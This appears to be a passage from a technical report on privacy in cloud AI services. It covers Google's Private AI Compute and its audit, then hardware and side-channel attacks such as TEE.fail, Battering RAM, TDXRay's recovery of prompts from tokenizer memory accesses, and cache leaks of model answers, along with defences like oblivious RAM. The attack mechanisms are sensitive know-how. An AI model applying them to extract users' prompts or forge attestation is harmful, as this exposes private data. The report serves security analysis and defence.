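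The white paper's answer to prompt injection no longer fits the product. The paper says that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, but later describes an optional web search that sends queries out of the sealed system in readable form. Better hardware or a more careful implementation of attestation would not remove that conflict.

The list is much less specific about an attacker who controls the host or has physical access to the machine. It groups host attacks, flaws in the TEE, physical attacks and compromised hardware as "unknown risks" and gives the same general defences for all of them, such as minimising the software in the CVM, monitoring the hosts and guarding the buildings. These defences make an attack harder, but the phone can't check most of them.

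The finding about tokens shows why it is hard to separate flaws in the implementation from flaws in the model. When the server splits a message into tokens, it looks up pieces of the text in a table, and the memory locations it reads depend on the text. AMD's encryption hides the contents of memory, but the host can still learn a lot about which locations the CVM uses. AMD treats some attacks of this kind as outside what SEV-SNP protects against. One could call this an implementation flaw, because Meta could reduce the risk by splitting the text on the phone, as Hess and colleagues suggested. But the flaw exists because the hardware leaves these memory accesses visible and each developer has to hide them.

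The auditors did not try this attack or test physical attacks on the chips. Their review treated it as a requirement that nobody can extract secrets from any AMD processor a phone might connect to. The audit shows that Meta made mistakes in using the TEE and corrected most of them, but it therefore provides little evidence about whether the TEE itself can withstand a determined attacker. Meta says it would consider turning Private Processing off if a hardware flaw weakened the guarantees and no fix was available soon.

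## Google's Private AI Compute

When it launched, Private AI Compute, Google's equivalent of WhatsApp's service, left Google to do most of the checking of AMD's signature that a phone running WhatsApp does itself before it sends a message. Google also designs the chips that run the model and owns the data centres, so its users depend on one company about as heavily as users of Apple's original system did.

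Google announced the service on 11 November 2025. The company promised in *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) that nobody but the user could access the data, "not even Google". Two features of Google's Pixel phones used the service first. Magic Cue's unprompted suggestions became more timely on the Pixel 10, and the Recorder app could summarise transcripts in more languages.

*A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* (Brooks, 2026) introduced a larger set of AI features for Android phones in May 2026. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* lists Private AI Compute among the technologies that protect data for Magic Cue and similar background features, but many of the new features run on the same infrastructure as Google's other products. Someone who asks Gemini to fill in a form may therefore have only Google's ordinary safeguards. Siri users were in a similar position when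 their dictated messages went to Apple's older servers.

### AMD processors and Google's own chips

Suppose a patient records a consultation with a doctor and asks Recorder for a summary. The transcript first passes through CVMs on AMD processors, protected by SEV-SNP as in WhatsApp's system. One group of these machines, the frontend, receives requests. Another, the pipeline, chooses where the model will run, and a third filters the answer. The model runs on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for AI.

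Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" with privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". The platform uses Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU, or later chips. According to the brief, these machines run only attested programs, allow no remote shell access and resist physical attempts to extract data. The checks at startup rely on Google's Titan security chip.

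Google wants a "comparable" result, but outsiders can't easily test whether the hardware achieves it. AMD issues a certificate for each of its chips and sells the same chips to researchers, who have broken some of them. A company that rents or buys AMD machines needs AMD's help, or a stolen key, to forge an attestation. With TPUs, Google designs the chip, supplies the keys that authenticate it and checks the result, so no outside chip maker has to confirm that a machine is genuine.

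The brief is also somewhat unclear about where AMD's protection ends. One sentence applies it to both CPU and TPU workloads, but a diagram labels only the frontend and the pipeline with AMD's technology, and labels the model servers with Titan.

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an audit by NCC Group, that users can't avoid trusting whoever builds the processor. The builder could add a hidden way to copy data out of it, and the encryption methods that would remove this danger are far too slow for AI. This is a good reason to accept that users must trust some chip maker, but it doesn't explain why that company should also run the service. When Apple rents Google's machines, it avoids this arrangement by requiring evidence from two independent vendors.

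In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which has confidential computing built into the hardware. Williams (2026), in *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security*, says it is aimed at organisations such as banks and health services. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* calls it Google's first confidential TPU, which suggests that the earlier hardened platform fell short of confidential computing. Google is marketing the chip to cloud customers, and its launch does not mean that Private AI Compute runs on it.

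### From the phone to the model

The phone, which already has the frontend's public key, opens an encrypted session using Oak Session, open-source software from Google's Project Oak. An internal Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it on the frontend's behalf, but only if the frontend presents a signed authorisation from Borg Prime, the system that manages all the tasks in Google's network. Borg Prime issues the authorisation only after checking the frontend's attestation. Google compares attestations with internal reference values that identify the software it has approved.

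The phone infers that Borg Prime approved the server, because the server could not decrypt the session without Keystore's help, and Keystore helps only servers that Borg Prime has approved. In the chain that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, Google therefore made the judgements about hardware and software that WhatsApp's app makes for itself.

The servers also check one another. Each creates a key pair at startup and obtains a short-lived authorisation for it from Borg Prime. When the frontend contacts the pipeline, each verifies the other's authorisation before they set up an encrypted channel. The pipeline and the TPU servers do the same.

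These checks would stop an employee from copying prompts by altering the frontend, because Borg Prime would not authorise the altered frontend and Keystore would not decrypt. Google manages Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware under separate procedures to prevent any single insider from subverting them.

The same checks do not restrain Google as a company. It could make Borg Prime approve a frontend that copied prompts, and the connection would look normal from the phone. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has robustly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". The protection against rogue staff is strong, but it does not guarantee that "not even Google" can read prompts.

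### What an outsider can check

At launch, Google published a fingerprint of each server program in a public ledger before the program handled any requests, but it did not publish the programs themselves. An outsider could see when the frontend changed, but not whether the change fixed a bug or copied transcripts. According to Anderson and colleagues, only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could verify the service.

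Even those auditors had incomplete instructions. Google had not explained how to tell which signing keys were genuine, so a check could have passed with an attacker's key. One checking tool repeated whatever text it received, so a doctored input could make it display a false success message. Google says it has corrected the tool. It was also unclear whether the log covered every settings file that affected security. Unmeasured settings files had caused serious flaws in both Apple's and Meta's systems.

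Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that in September Google revised its technical brief and released the results of an independent audit, along with a public record of its server programs that is meant to be tamper-proof. Phones will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. If phones compare it with the public record themselves, users will depend much less on Borg Prime's assessment of it. Pogorelec does not mention Google releasing the programs themselves, as Apple has promised to do for its own system on Google's cloud. Without the programs, researchers can confirm which version is running but must rely on Google or its auditors to know what it does.

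Outsiders can check somewhat more on the phone. Google keeps a public log of its Android software, which lets researchers detect an unauthorised version even if it carries a valid signature. Pixel owners can also see when their phone has used Private AI Compute by checking its network log.

### The NCC Group review

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). They spent 21 of those days on the overall design in April and May 2025. From June to September, they spent 20 on the session software and attestation, and 44 on the frontend, the address-hiding relay, the transparency log, crash reports and outgoing connections. They spent the other 15 preparing the public report.

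The audit excluded AMD's platform and the phone apps. It included the TPU platform in its study of the overall design, but none of its detailed reviews examined the TPU hardware. The audit therefore provides useful evidence about the software that connects the machines, but little about whether either kind of machine could withstand an attack on its hardware.

The consultants reported 11 findings and rated none of them high or critical:

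| Finding | Rating | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on queued messages | Medium | An attacker could exhaust a program's memory |
| No limit on attestation data | Medium | An attacker could exhaust a program's memory |
| Timing reveals who sent a request | Medium | Google or an insider could identify some users |
| Incomplete record of the session's setup | Low | An attacker might interfere with the protocol |
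| Weak checks on phones' certificates | Low | The server might accept a certificate it should reject |
| Incorrect documentation | Low | Developers might misuse the session software |
| Malicious apps can use up a phone's quota | Low | A legitimate user could lose access |
| Google and a relay company could collude | Informational | They could match users to requests |
| Stolen manufacturer certificates | Informational | Google might have to block genuine phones |
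| Keys extracted from phones | Informational | Someone could evade usage limits |
| Crash tool shows error messages | Informational | Private text could appear in them |

The incomplete record concerns the messages a phone and server exchange to set up a session. Normally each side computes a fingerprint of the whole exchange, and if the two differ, somebody has altered a message on the way. Oak Session's fingerprint left out part of the exchange. Anderson and colleagues did not determine whether an attacker could exploit this.

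They also noticed that the function that ties an attestation to the current session reported success when there was no successful attestation to check. Other parts of the program should prevent that situation, so they recorded the behavior as an observation and suggested that the function report failure instead.

For some checks, the consultants had to rely on Google. They lacked permission to examine crashes directly, so Google's staff crashed the three main programs while the consultants watched on a shared screen. None of the programs saved a copy of its memory, but error messages were visible. Google replied that it removes everything from such messages except wording fixed in the source code. An error message could include "Could not summarise", for example, but not the transcript that caused the error. The consultants also lightly reviewed more than 370 services that the programs could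 contact. Google acknowledged that these restrictions guard against accidents but that a malicious program could ignore them.

When the report came out, Google was still working on the two memory problems, the session record and the timing leak. The report lists all 11 findings as "reported" and none as fixed. Meta, by contrast, had fixed most of NCC Group's findings by the end of the WhatsApp audit.

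### How timing can identify a user

Google hides users' network addresses with relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly. Before using one, the phone identifies itself to a Google server, called the issuance server, and obtains an anonymous credential through a method called Blind RSA. Google publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. The numbers are chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by *N*. The phone hides its credential *m* by multiplying it by *r*ᵉ, where *r* is random. Google signs the product and returns

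(*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r* (mod *N*).

The phone divides by *r*, which leaves *m*ᵈ, Google's signature on a credential that Google never saw. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e*, so Cloudflare and Fastly don't need Google's secret to check it. In Meta's version, the checker needs the secret number.

The issuance server can identify the phone but has no access to its request, which goes to the frontend without the phone's identity. But Google runs both servers and can compare when each was active. If only one phone identifies itself at a given moment and a request arrives just afterwards, the request almost certainly came from that phone. Each of the four steps in setting up a connection narrows the possible times. People with unusual habits, such as regularly uploading very large documents or always sending two requests together, are also easier to recognise.

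Google called the risk theoretical because the traffic of the many people using the service at once hides any one person's traffic. Anderson and colleagues partly accepted this and rated the leak's exploitability as low. They still rated the leak medium overall and called timing attacks "the most prominent risk to the privacy of users", because a lone insider could conceivably attempt one and would probably go undetected.

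Some invented numbers help to test Google's reason. Imagine 10 million phones that together make 1,000 connections a second at random times, and an observer who can narrow a request down to two seconds. About 2,000 phones could have sent it, which is good protection. In a quiet period with five connections a second, only about 10 could have. And if the observer knows that two requests came from the same person, the number of other phones that happen to fit both times is on average

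2,000 × 2,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.4.

So a crowd that hides one request well may hardly hide two if something links them. Real phones are also less random than these because, for example, a feature that summarises calls runs when a call takes place. Google's reason holds for an ordinary request at a busy time, but not for everyone. It doesn't support the claim in Google's brief that singling out a user's data is "computationally infeasible".

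Timing alone would reveal who sent a request but not its contents. This leak matters most if the other protections have already failed. For example, if Google approved a frontend that copied prompts, the relay would be the only remaining obstacle to targeting one person. Apple's devices collect anonymous credentials in batches, which makes it harder to link a device identifying itself with its later use of a credential. Google's phones can't do this for every step, because one credential must include a number that the server has just issued for that session.

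Private AI Compute has so far erased everything when a task ends, but Google plans to add a memory that could make requests easier to link. In Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), Google announced that this memory would be available across a user's devices. Pogorelec explains that Google would store each person's memory encrypted, with the keys held only on that person's devices. For each request, a sealed machine would temporarily decrypt the memory, update it and encrypt it again.

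Between requests, Google would hold only data it could not read, and a court could not compel it to hand over keys it did not have. But the service would have to find the right person's memory each time, presumably using a label that stays the same across requests. If the label were visible outside the sealed machine, an observer could use it to link that person's requests. The current design avoids this by starting a new session for every prompt.

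## TEE.fail: reading a server's memory traffic

The auditors of WhatsApp's and Google's services did not test whether an attacker could extract secrets from the processors those services run on. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs physical access to the server, control of its host software and equipment that costs less than $1,000.

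Lee, Jung and colleagues had already shown in 2020, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, that someone watching the connection between a processor and its memory could learn which memory locations a protected program was using. But the equipment reportedly cost about $170,000, which made the threat easy to dismiss. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call that figure vastly overestimated and say a hobbyist could now carry out the attack.

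The researchers demonstrated TEE.fail on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors, which use DDR5, the current type of server memory. The attack works against Intel's TDX, which protects Apple's requests on Google's machines, and AMD's SEV-SNP, which WhatsApp and Google use. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

### How repetition gives away a secret

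A server's memory chips sit outside the processor, so a TEE encrypts data before sending it to them. Intel's and AMD's server processors do this deterministically, which means that the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. In symbols,

*C* = *E*(*K*, *A*, *V*),

where *V* is the value, *A* is its address, *K* is the encryption key and *C* is what an observer sees on the wiring. As long as the key stays the same, nothing in the formula changes from one moment to the next.

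Suppose a program keeps a single answer at address 40 and stores it three times:

| Time | Value stored | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 9f2c |
| 2 | no | 71ab |
| 3 | yes | 9f2c |

The observer can tell that the first and third answers are the same, even without being able to decrypt 9f2c. If the observer also knows that the program always starts with "yes", they know the third answer is "yes" too. Encryption that mixed a fresh number into every write would have produced a different ciphertext the third time.

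Intel (2026) acknowledges this in a technical paper on its memory protections. Intel calls the method a codebook and says it keeps data confidential only from someone who sees the encrypted version once. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and an observer can build a separate dictionary for each block.

The size of the blocks makes it hard to read an ordinary prompt this way. If a server stores each token in four bytes, a block holds four tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ combinations of four. Nobody could compile a dictionary that large, though an observer might recognise a phrase that often appeared at the same address. Cryptographic keys are an easier target. A program that signs data with a secret key may repeatedly handle values from a small set, in an order that depends on the key, so an observer who recognises the repeats can work out the key.

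On the AMD machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a CVM. OpenSSL's developers had written this code so that its timing would not depend on the key. The researchers had turned on Ciphertext Hiding, an AMD feature that stops the host's software from reading a CVM's encrypted memory. Neither precaution stopped the attack, because the researchers compared encrypted values on the wiring. The extracted keys belonged to the software in the CVM, not to the part of AMD's chip that signs attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a different, software-only attack that did extract the secret behind AMD's attestation keys on older Milan processors.

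Intel's older TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), originally used stronger memory encryption that varied with every write. SGX seals off part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, and it first ran on PCs. That version supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, about enough for the KV caches of two conversations like the 2,000-token one described earlier. To support a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up the variation and the protection against replaying old data. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't repair the encryption on existing chips with a microcode update, the usual way to change a processor's behavior after it is sold.

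### A false identity for any machine

The most damaging key the researchers extracted was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies this key for each machine, and the machine uses it to certify the attestation key that signs reports. With the stolen key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked. The machine they took it from was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status, so requiring a minimum patch level would not have excluded it.

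Stealing this key is worse than stealing a single message because it lets an attacker make an unprotected computer pass as a sealed one. In the earlier example, the phone would send the doctor's message only to a server running the logged software with the fingerprint 7c1e. A forged report can contain 7c1e, the phone's new random number and a public key that belongs to the attacker's computer. The stolen key gives the report a valid signature, and the log receipt is valid because the provider did log 7c1e. The phone then sends the message, and the attacker can read it and return a false summary.

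The attacker can keep doing this after leaving the building, until somebody revokes the key, but still has to get the phone's traffic to the fake server. That is much easier for an insider at the provider than for a stranger. Relays like Apple's and Meta's make it hard to divert a specific person's requests.

The forgery also undermines Nvidia's protection, although the researchers did not steal a key from a GPU. Nvidia relies on the CVM to check the GPU and set up a secure connection to it. Chuang and colleagues forged the CVM's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. This showed that a sealed Nvidia GPU existed somewhere, but not that it was processing the user's data. The researchers were therefore able to pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads with no TEE protection.

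They tried this on two applications built with dstack, one of them a chat interface for a language model. Dstack is a toolkit from Phala, the company that runs the gateway for Venice's encrypted prompts. The researchers say they can break TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack.

Protecting only the attestation key would not be enough. Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts inside SGX, shares one master key among all the machines that validate its transactions. The researchers did not need Intel's attestation key to get this master key. They extracted a different key from one machine and used it to get the master key, which exposed the whole network's private data. Apple's own nodes each have a separate private key, so a similar theft from one node would expose far less.

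### Battering RAM and WireTap

Researchers had published two related attacks a few weeks earlier, both on servers with the older DDR4 memory. All three attacks, including TEE.fail, place a device called an interposer between the processor and the memory.

| Attack | What the attacker needed | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (DDR4) | Physical access, privileged access to the host's software and a device costing under €50 | Extracted protected data from Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
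| WireTap (DDR4) | Physical access and a device that watches memory traffic | Matched encrypted values in SGX's memory to their contents |
| TEE.fail (DDR5) | Physical access, control of the host's software and equipment costing under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys and signing keys inside an AMD CVM |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with it. It makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so the attacker can reach protected data through the wrong one. The same team used a similar method in their 2024 attack, BadRAM, which Intel and AMD addressed with software fixes. The check for duplicate addresses runs only when the machine starts, so Battering RAM got past it.

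KU Leuven, the university where much of the Battering RAM team works, says that data-centre maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Another attack, DDRop, exploits the lack of protection against old data. The Hacker News reports that it works against TDX, SGX on servers and SEV-SNP, and that the attacker needs only brief access to the machine and a device costing under $200.

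### What the chip makers exclude

Neither Intel nor AMD treated TEE.fail as a flaw to fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, the same answer it gave to Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the research did not change the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

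There is a reasonable case for this. An attacker has to get into a guarded building and open a particular server, while a software flaw can expose thousands of machines to remote attack. Stronger encryption would also use memory and reduce speed, both of which large AI models need.

But the exclusion fits badly with how companies describe the technology. Intel's white paper *Confidential Computing* tells customers that they keep the decryption key, "preventing access by cloud provider or other entities". The technical paper defines TDX as protecting a CVM from the cloud administrator, but a table in the same paper lists only "partial" protection of confidentiality against physical attacks and no protection against replayed data. Both descriptions can be true if "cloud provider" means the provider's software and the staff who manage it remotely, but the provider also owns the building and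 can send someone to open the server.

Google's promise that "not even Google" can access data in Private AI Compute has the same problem. AMD, whose processors receive the prompts, does not promise that they will withstand an owner who attaches equipment to the memory, so for that part of the system users depend on Google to keep its own staff from doing this. Chuang and colleagues advise on their poster that "users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

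The gap is widest in blockchain networks that let anyone contribute a machine, from any location, if it passes attestation. An attacker can join such a network with a server at home.

The chip makers have since made limited changes. In December 2025 AMD patched another flaw that requires physical access, although it considered that flaw out of scope too, according to *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD could update. Intel has introduced Platform Ownership Endorsements, which let a machine's owner sign a statement of ownership. This helps users reject a stranger's server but does not change the memory encryption. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

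### Which attackers the countermeasures leave

Software developers can reduce the leak by mixing random values into sensitive data. Intel warns that doing this once only makes the attacker's dictionary larger. Changing the random values on every write works better but uses more memory. Developers would also have to find all the data worth protecting, and an observer could still learn from anything they missed.

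Most other proposals try to establish that a server is somewhere an attacker can't reach. Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each of its machines, containing the chip's unique number. Suppose an attacker buys an Intel server, extracts its key at home and forges a report. Intel's certificate ties that key to chip 5501. If the provider has never certified chip 5501, the phone refuses to connect. In Sakurai's tests on TDX, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

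The check stops the attacker with a server at home, but not one who steals a key from a certified machine, because the forged reports then carry an approved number. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes supply-chain tampering and attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. Meta's list of authorised hosts and Apple's hardware ledger leave similar gaps, although Apple also inspects its supply chain. The organisation that signs the list is usually the one the user wants to keep out. A WhatsApp user who learns that a server belongs to Meta can rule out a stranger's machine, but Meta's own technicians still have physical access to it.

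Intel's endorsements work in much the same way but cover only Intel's TEEs. The format has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement, so its expiry date matters a great deal, according to *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by three Intel employees. Intel's tool sets that date five years ahead by default. If an owner sold a server after one year, the old endorsement could stay valid for four more unless the owner or the verifier took other steps. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. AMD offers cloud providers an attestation key that identifies the provider, but it works only with SEV-SNP, and Sakurai doubts that other organisations can get one.

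A second root of trust makes a single stolen key less useful. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a scheme called Data Center Execution Assurance, which Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes as combining assurances from the chip maker and the data-centre operator. The operator certifies a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that may be a chip or software, and the scheme ties the CVM to it. An attacker who forged Intel's report would still lack the operator's half of the evidence. The operator itself would have that half, and it also has access to the hardware. Sakurai, whose design competes with this one, objects that TPMs have their own weaknesses and take 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a report, which is slow. Apple's two-vendor rule on Google's machines also stops a thief who has only Intel's key, but it may not stop someone with long physical access.

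The Proof of Cloud Alliance reduces dependence on any one company by having several organisations keep a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members can witness a machine's installation in person and attach radio tags that reveal tampering, and a majority must approve each new entry. The register gives outsiders better evidence than a provider's own list, but they still depend on the tags to show whether someone has opened the machine since the inspection. A dishonest majority could also approve a false entry.

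All of these measures depend on the security of the data centre. Locks, cameras and tamper switches can stop an intruder and make it riskier for a technician to act alone. They offer much less protection if the owner orders the attack or a government compels the owner to allow it, because the owner controls the data centre's security. They also do nothing against attacks such as TDXRay, which need only the host's software.

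## TDXRay and Whisper Leak: inferring prompts without decrypting them

Someone who controls only the host's software can recover a user's prompt from a machine protected by Intel TDX, as Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues showed in *TDXRay*. The researchers, from the University of California San Diego, the German security institute CISPA and Google, presented the attack at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

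TDXRay assumes that a malicious cloud operator or an intruder controls the host. The host worked out the words of a prompt by watching which parts of memory the confidential virtual machine (CVM) used while splitting the prompt into tokens, without decrypting any of that memory.

### Why a look-up table gives away the words

The program that splits text into tokens, the tokenizer, keeps the model's vocabulary in a table. To find a word's number, it calculates from the letters where in the table to look, then reads that place in memory. As long as the program keeps running, the same word leads to the same place. A tiny invented table shows the problem:

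| Address | Text stored there | Token number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | fever | 812 |
| 24 | stop | 95 |
| 31 | taking | 407 |
| 58 | warfarin | 2260 |

TDX encrypts every row of the tokenizer's vocabulary table, but this doesn't protect the prompt, because anyone can download the vocabulary of a public model. Only the choice of rows is secret, and the addresses the tokenizer reads reveal it. For example, if it reads addresses 24, 31 and 58 in that order, the prompt was "stop taking warfarin".

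The host can't read the CVM's memory, but it still manages that memory and shares the processor's caches (small stores of recently used data) with the CVM. Using both, the host can narrow down each of the CVM's memory accesses to a 64-byte block.

A sealed GPU offers no protection against this attack, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU. Keeping the model's weights secret doesn't help either, because the attacker needs only the vocabulary, which companies usually leave unchanged when they adapt a public model.

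### How much the host recovered

Hornetz and colleagues tested small versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters, in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program, on an Intel Xeon 6736P server processor. They gave each model 500 one-sentence questions and let the host observe each question once. The tokenizer also looks up many fragments that it doesn't end up using, so the researchers had another language model, GPT-5 nano, pick out the prompt from all the fragments.

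They scored each result by its similarity to the original,

similarity = 1 − *d* / *L*,

where *d* is the number of single-character changes that would turn one text into the other and *L* is the length of the longer text. If "warfarin" came back as "warfarim", the similarity would be 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 percent.

In a second test, the prompts were 500 invented customer profiles, and only exact matches counted.

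| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles that gave up the full payment card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles that gave up the US Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

A user would hardly notice the attack, because the tokenizer under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds per question with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

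These figures assume that the host already knows where the tokenizer keeps each entry. Learning this took about six hours with Llama, and the host has to start again whenever the program restarts. Restarting often would hinder the attack, although Hornetz and colleagues describe ways to make this stage much shorter. The attack as they present it would not work against a secret vocabulary built from scratch, but such vocabularies are rare. They tested the attack on a CVM with a single processor core, and not on a commercial server, which handles many prompts at once on many cores.

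Hornetz and colleagues told Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about their findings in November 2025. Apple's rule that Google's machines may run only published host software defends against this kind of observer, unless someone bypasses it. Meta's position is less clear because it left open the same weakness in WhatsApp's system, which Trail of Bits had rated informational. The TDXRay experiments did not test the AMD processors WhatsApp uses, but the high recovery rates on Intel make that rating look too low.

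### The chip makers' replies

Intel replied in an April security notice, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak if developers follow its guidance on side channels by avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets. In May, AMD responded in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that the techniques are "already known, documented, and out-of-scope" for SEV-SNP, and that the research reveals no new vulnerability in its products. AMD gives developers much the same advice as Intel.

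Software can close this leak, as the chip makers say, but programmers have mostly applied such advice to cryptographic code, where the secret is a short key and specialists write the few routines that handle it. In a tokenizer, the whole prompt is secret, so every look-up depends on a secret. Following the advice therefore means replacing the tokenizer's central look-up table. Attestation doesn't show users whether a developer has done this.

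Hornetz and colleagues think the hardware should change too. Intel could let a CVM's owner switch off the memory-management functions that the host misuses, since many services never need them. It could also redesign the caches so that the host's activity no longer interferes with the CVM's. The researchers did not test either idea, and the second would require new chips.

### Hiding which entry the program reads

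*TENNOR* (2026) calls a computation oblivious if its pattern of memory accesses depends only on public information, such as the length of the input. The crudest way to make a tokenizer oblivious is to read the entire table for every look-up, which for Llama 3.2 would mean reading 128,256 entries each time.

Oblivious RAM, which the cryptographers Goldreich and Ostrovsky introduced, hides the pattern with much less reading. In one version, a program with 10,000 entries adds 100 dummy entries and shuffles all 10,100 into a secret order. When it needs an entry for the first time, it reads that entry's shuffled location and keeps a copy in a small store called the stash. If it needs the entry again, it takes the copy from the stash and reads an unused dummy instead. It searches the whole stash every time, so the search reveals nothing. An observer sees the program read a new, random-looking location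 at each look-up and can't tell a repeated word from a new one. After 100 look-ups the program may have used every dummy, so it shuffles everything again.

When Hornetz and colleagues tried an existing oblivious table, each look-up took between 53 and 369 times as long. They considered this acceptable because a look-up still took only microseconds, far less time than running the model. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *OTRO*, where they put a standard form of oblivious RAM into a working system with a TDX machine and an Nvidia H100. The tokenizer ran 19.3 times slower, and users waited on average 3.1 times as long for the first token. This measurement better reflects what a user would notice because it covers the whole wait for that token.

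Lee and colleagues designed OTRO to remove most of this delay. A tokenizer reads its table without changing it, so OTRO can keep dozens of copies, each in a different secret order. While one copy serves look-ups, the processor reshuffles the used ones. OTRO also splits long prompts into chunks so the GPU can start on the first chunk while the CPU works on the next.

With three of the four models tested, answers to 100,000-word prompts started slightly sooner than on an unprotected system, because of the chunking. At 2,000 words, the wait was 1.8 to 2.1 times as long, but still only about a quarter of a second. The doctor's message is shorter than that, so the doctor might not notice the delay, even though it is proportionally larger. The copies take up 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory. The fourth model, a small version of Gemma, read prompts faster than the reshuffling could keep up with, and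 answers to long prompts took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long to start.

OTRO does not hide the length of a prompt. To measure how much this reveals, Lee and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows that the prompt is one of 20,000 on a list. Identifying it takes log₂(20,000) ≈ 14.3 bits of information, and its length in bytes provides 8.75 of them, which leaves about 2^5.54 ≈ 47 candidates. If the attacker could also count the look-ups exactly, only about three would remain, so OTRO adds dummy look-ups to obscure the count. A real attacker has no such list, and length alone does not reveal the words of an unknown message, though it can help confirm a guess.

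### Recovering the answer on a personal computer

The server also uses a table to turn the model's output from token numbers back into text, a step called detokenization. Hornetz and colleagues expected this step to leak in a similar way but did not test it.

*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes an attack on this step when the victim runs a model on a personal computer without a TEE. The attacker is a program on the same computer, such as a malicious add-on, without administrator rights. It shares a processor core with the model's software and monitors the core's cache. It can also send the model its own requests beforehand to learn how the cache responds to known words.

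The attacker sees much less detail than the host does in TDXRay. The attacker can watch only 64 groups of cache locations, so each group corresponds on average to about 500 of the 32,000 tokens in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and to about 2,000 in Llama 3. Because a single observation almost never identifies a token, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to find a plausible text that fitted the whole sequence of observations.

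The researchers counted a reconstruction as successful if another language model rated it as having the same meaning as the original. By that standard, they recovered between 57 and 87 percent of answers to general questions, depending on the model and computer, and between 60 and 93 percent of answers to medical ones. The standard was lenient, though. One reconstruction counted as successful had changed "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" to "Cyanobacteria and fungi", from which an eavesdropper would learn nothing useful about the patient.

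The attack also weakened in more realistic conditions. On a newer Intel processor, it recovered the opening of 38 percent of Phi-3-mini's answers, compared with 58 to 62 percent in the matching tests on older ones. Against OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, the figure was 30 percent.

Running a model at home therefore keeps the prompt away from a provider but not necessarily from other software on the computer. Preventing two programs from sharing a core blocks this attack but reduces the processor's performance by 25 to 35 percent. None of the experiments involved a sealed server, so they don't show that one leaks its answers. OTRO protects detokenization anyway, which adds less than 1 percent to the time between tokens because the model produces them so slowly.

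### Recognising a topic from encrypted traffic

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network sees much less than the host or a program on the user's computer. TLS encryption hides the text of an answer but barely changes its size:

encrypted size = original size + a constant.

Many assistants send each token as soon as the model produces it. If each packet added a constant 100 bytes to its token, the words "Take", "two" and "tablets" would travel as packets of 104, 103 and 107 bytes. Many words have three letters, so one packet reveals little. But a long answer produces hundreds of packet sizes and pauses between packets, and answers on the same subject tend to produce similar patterns.

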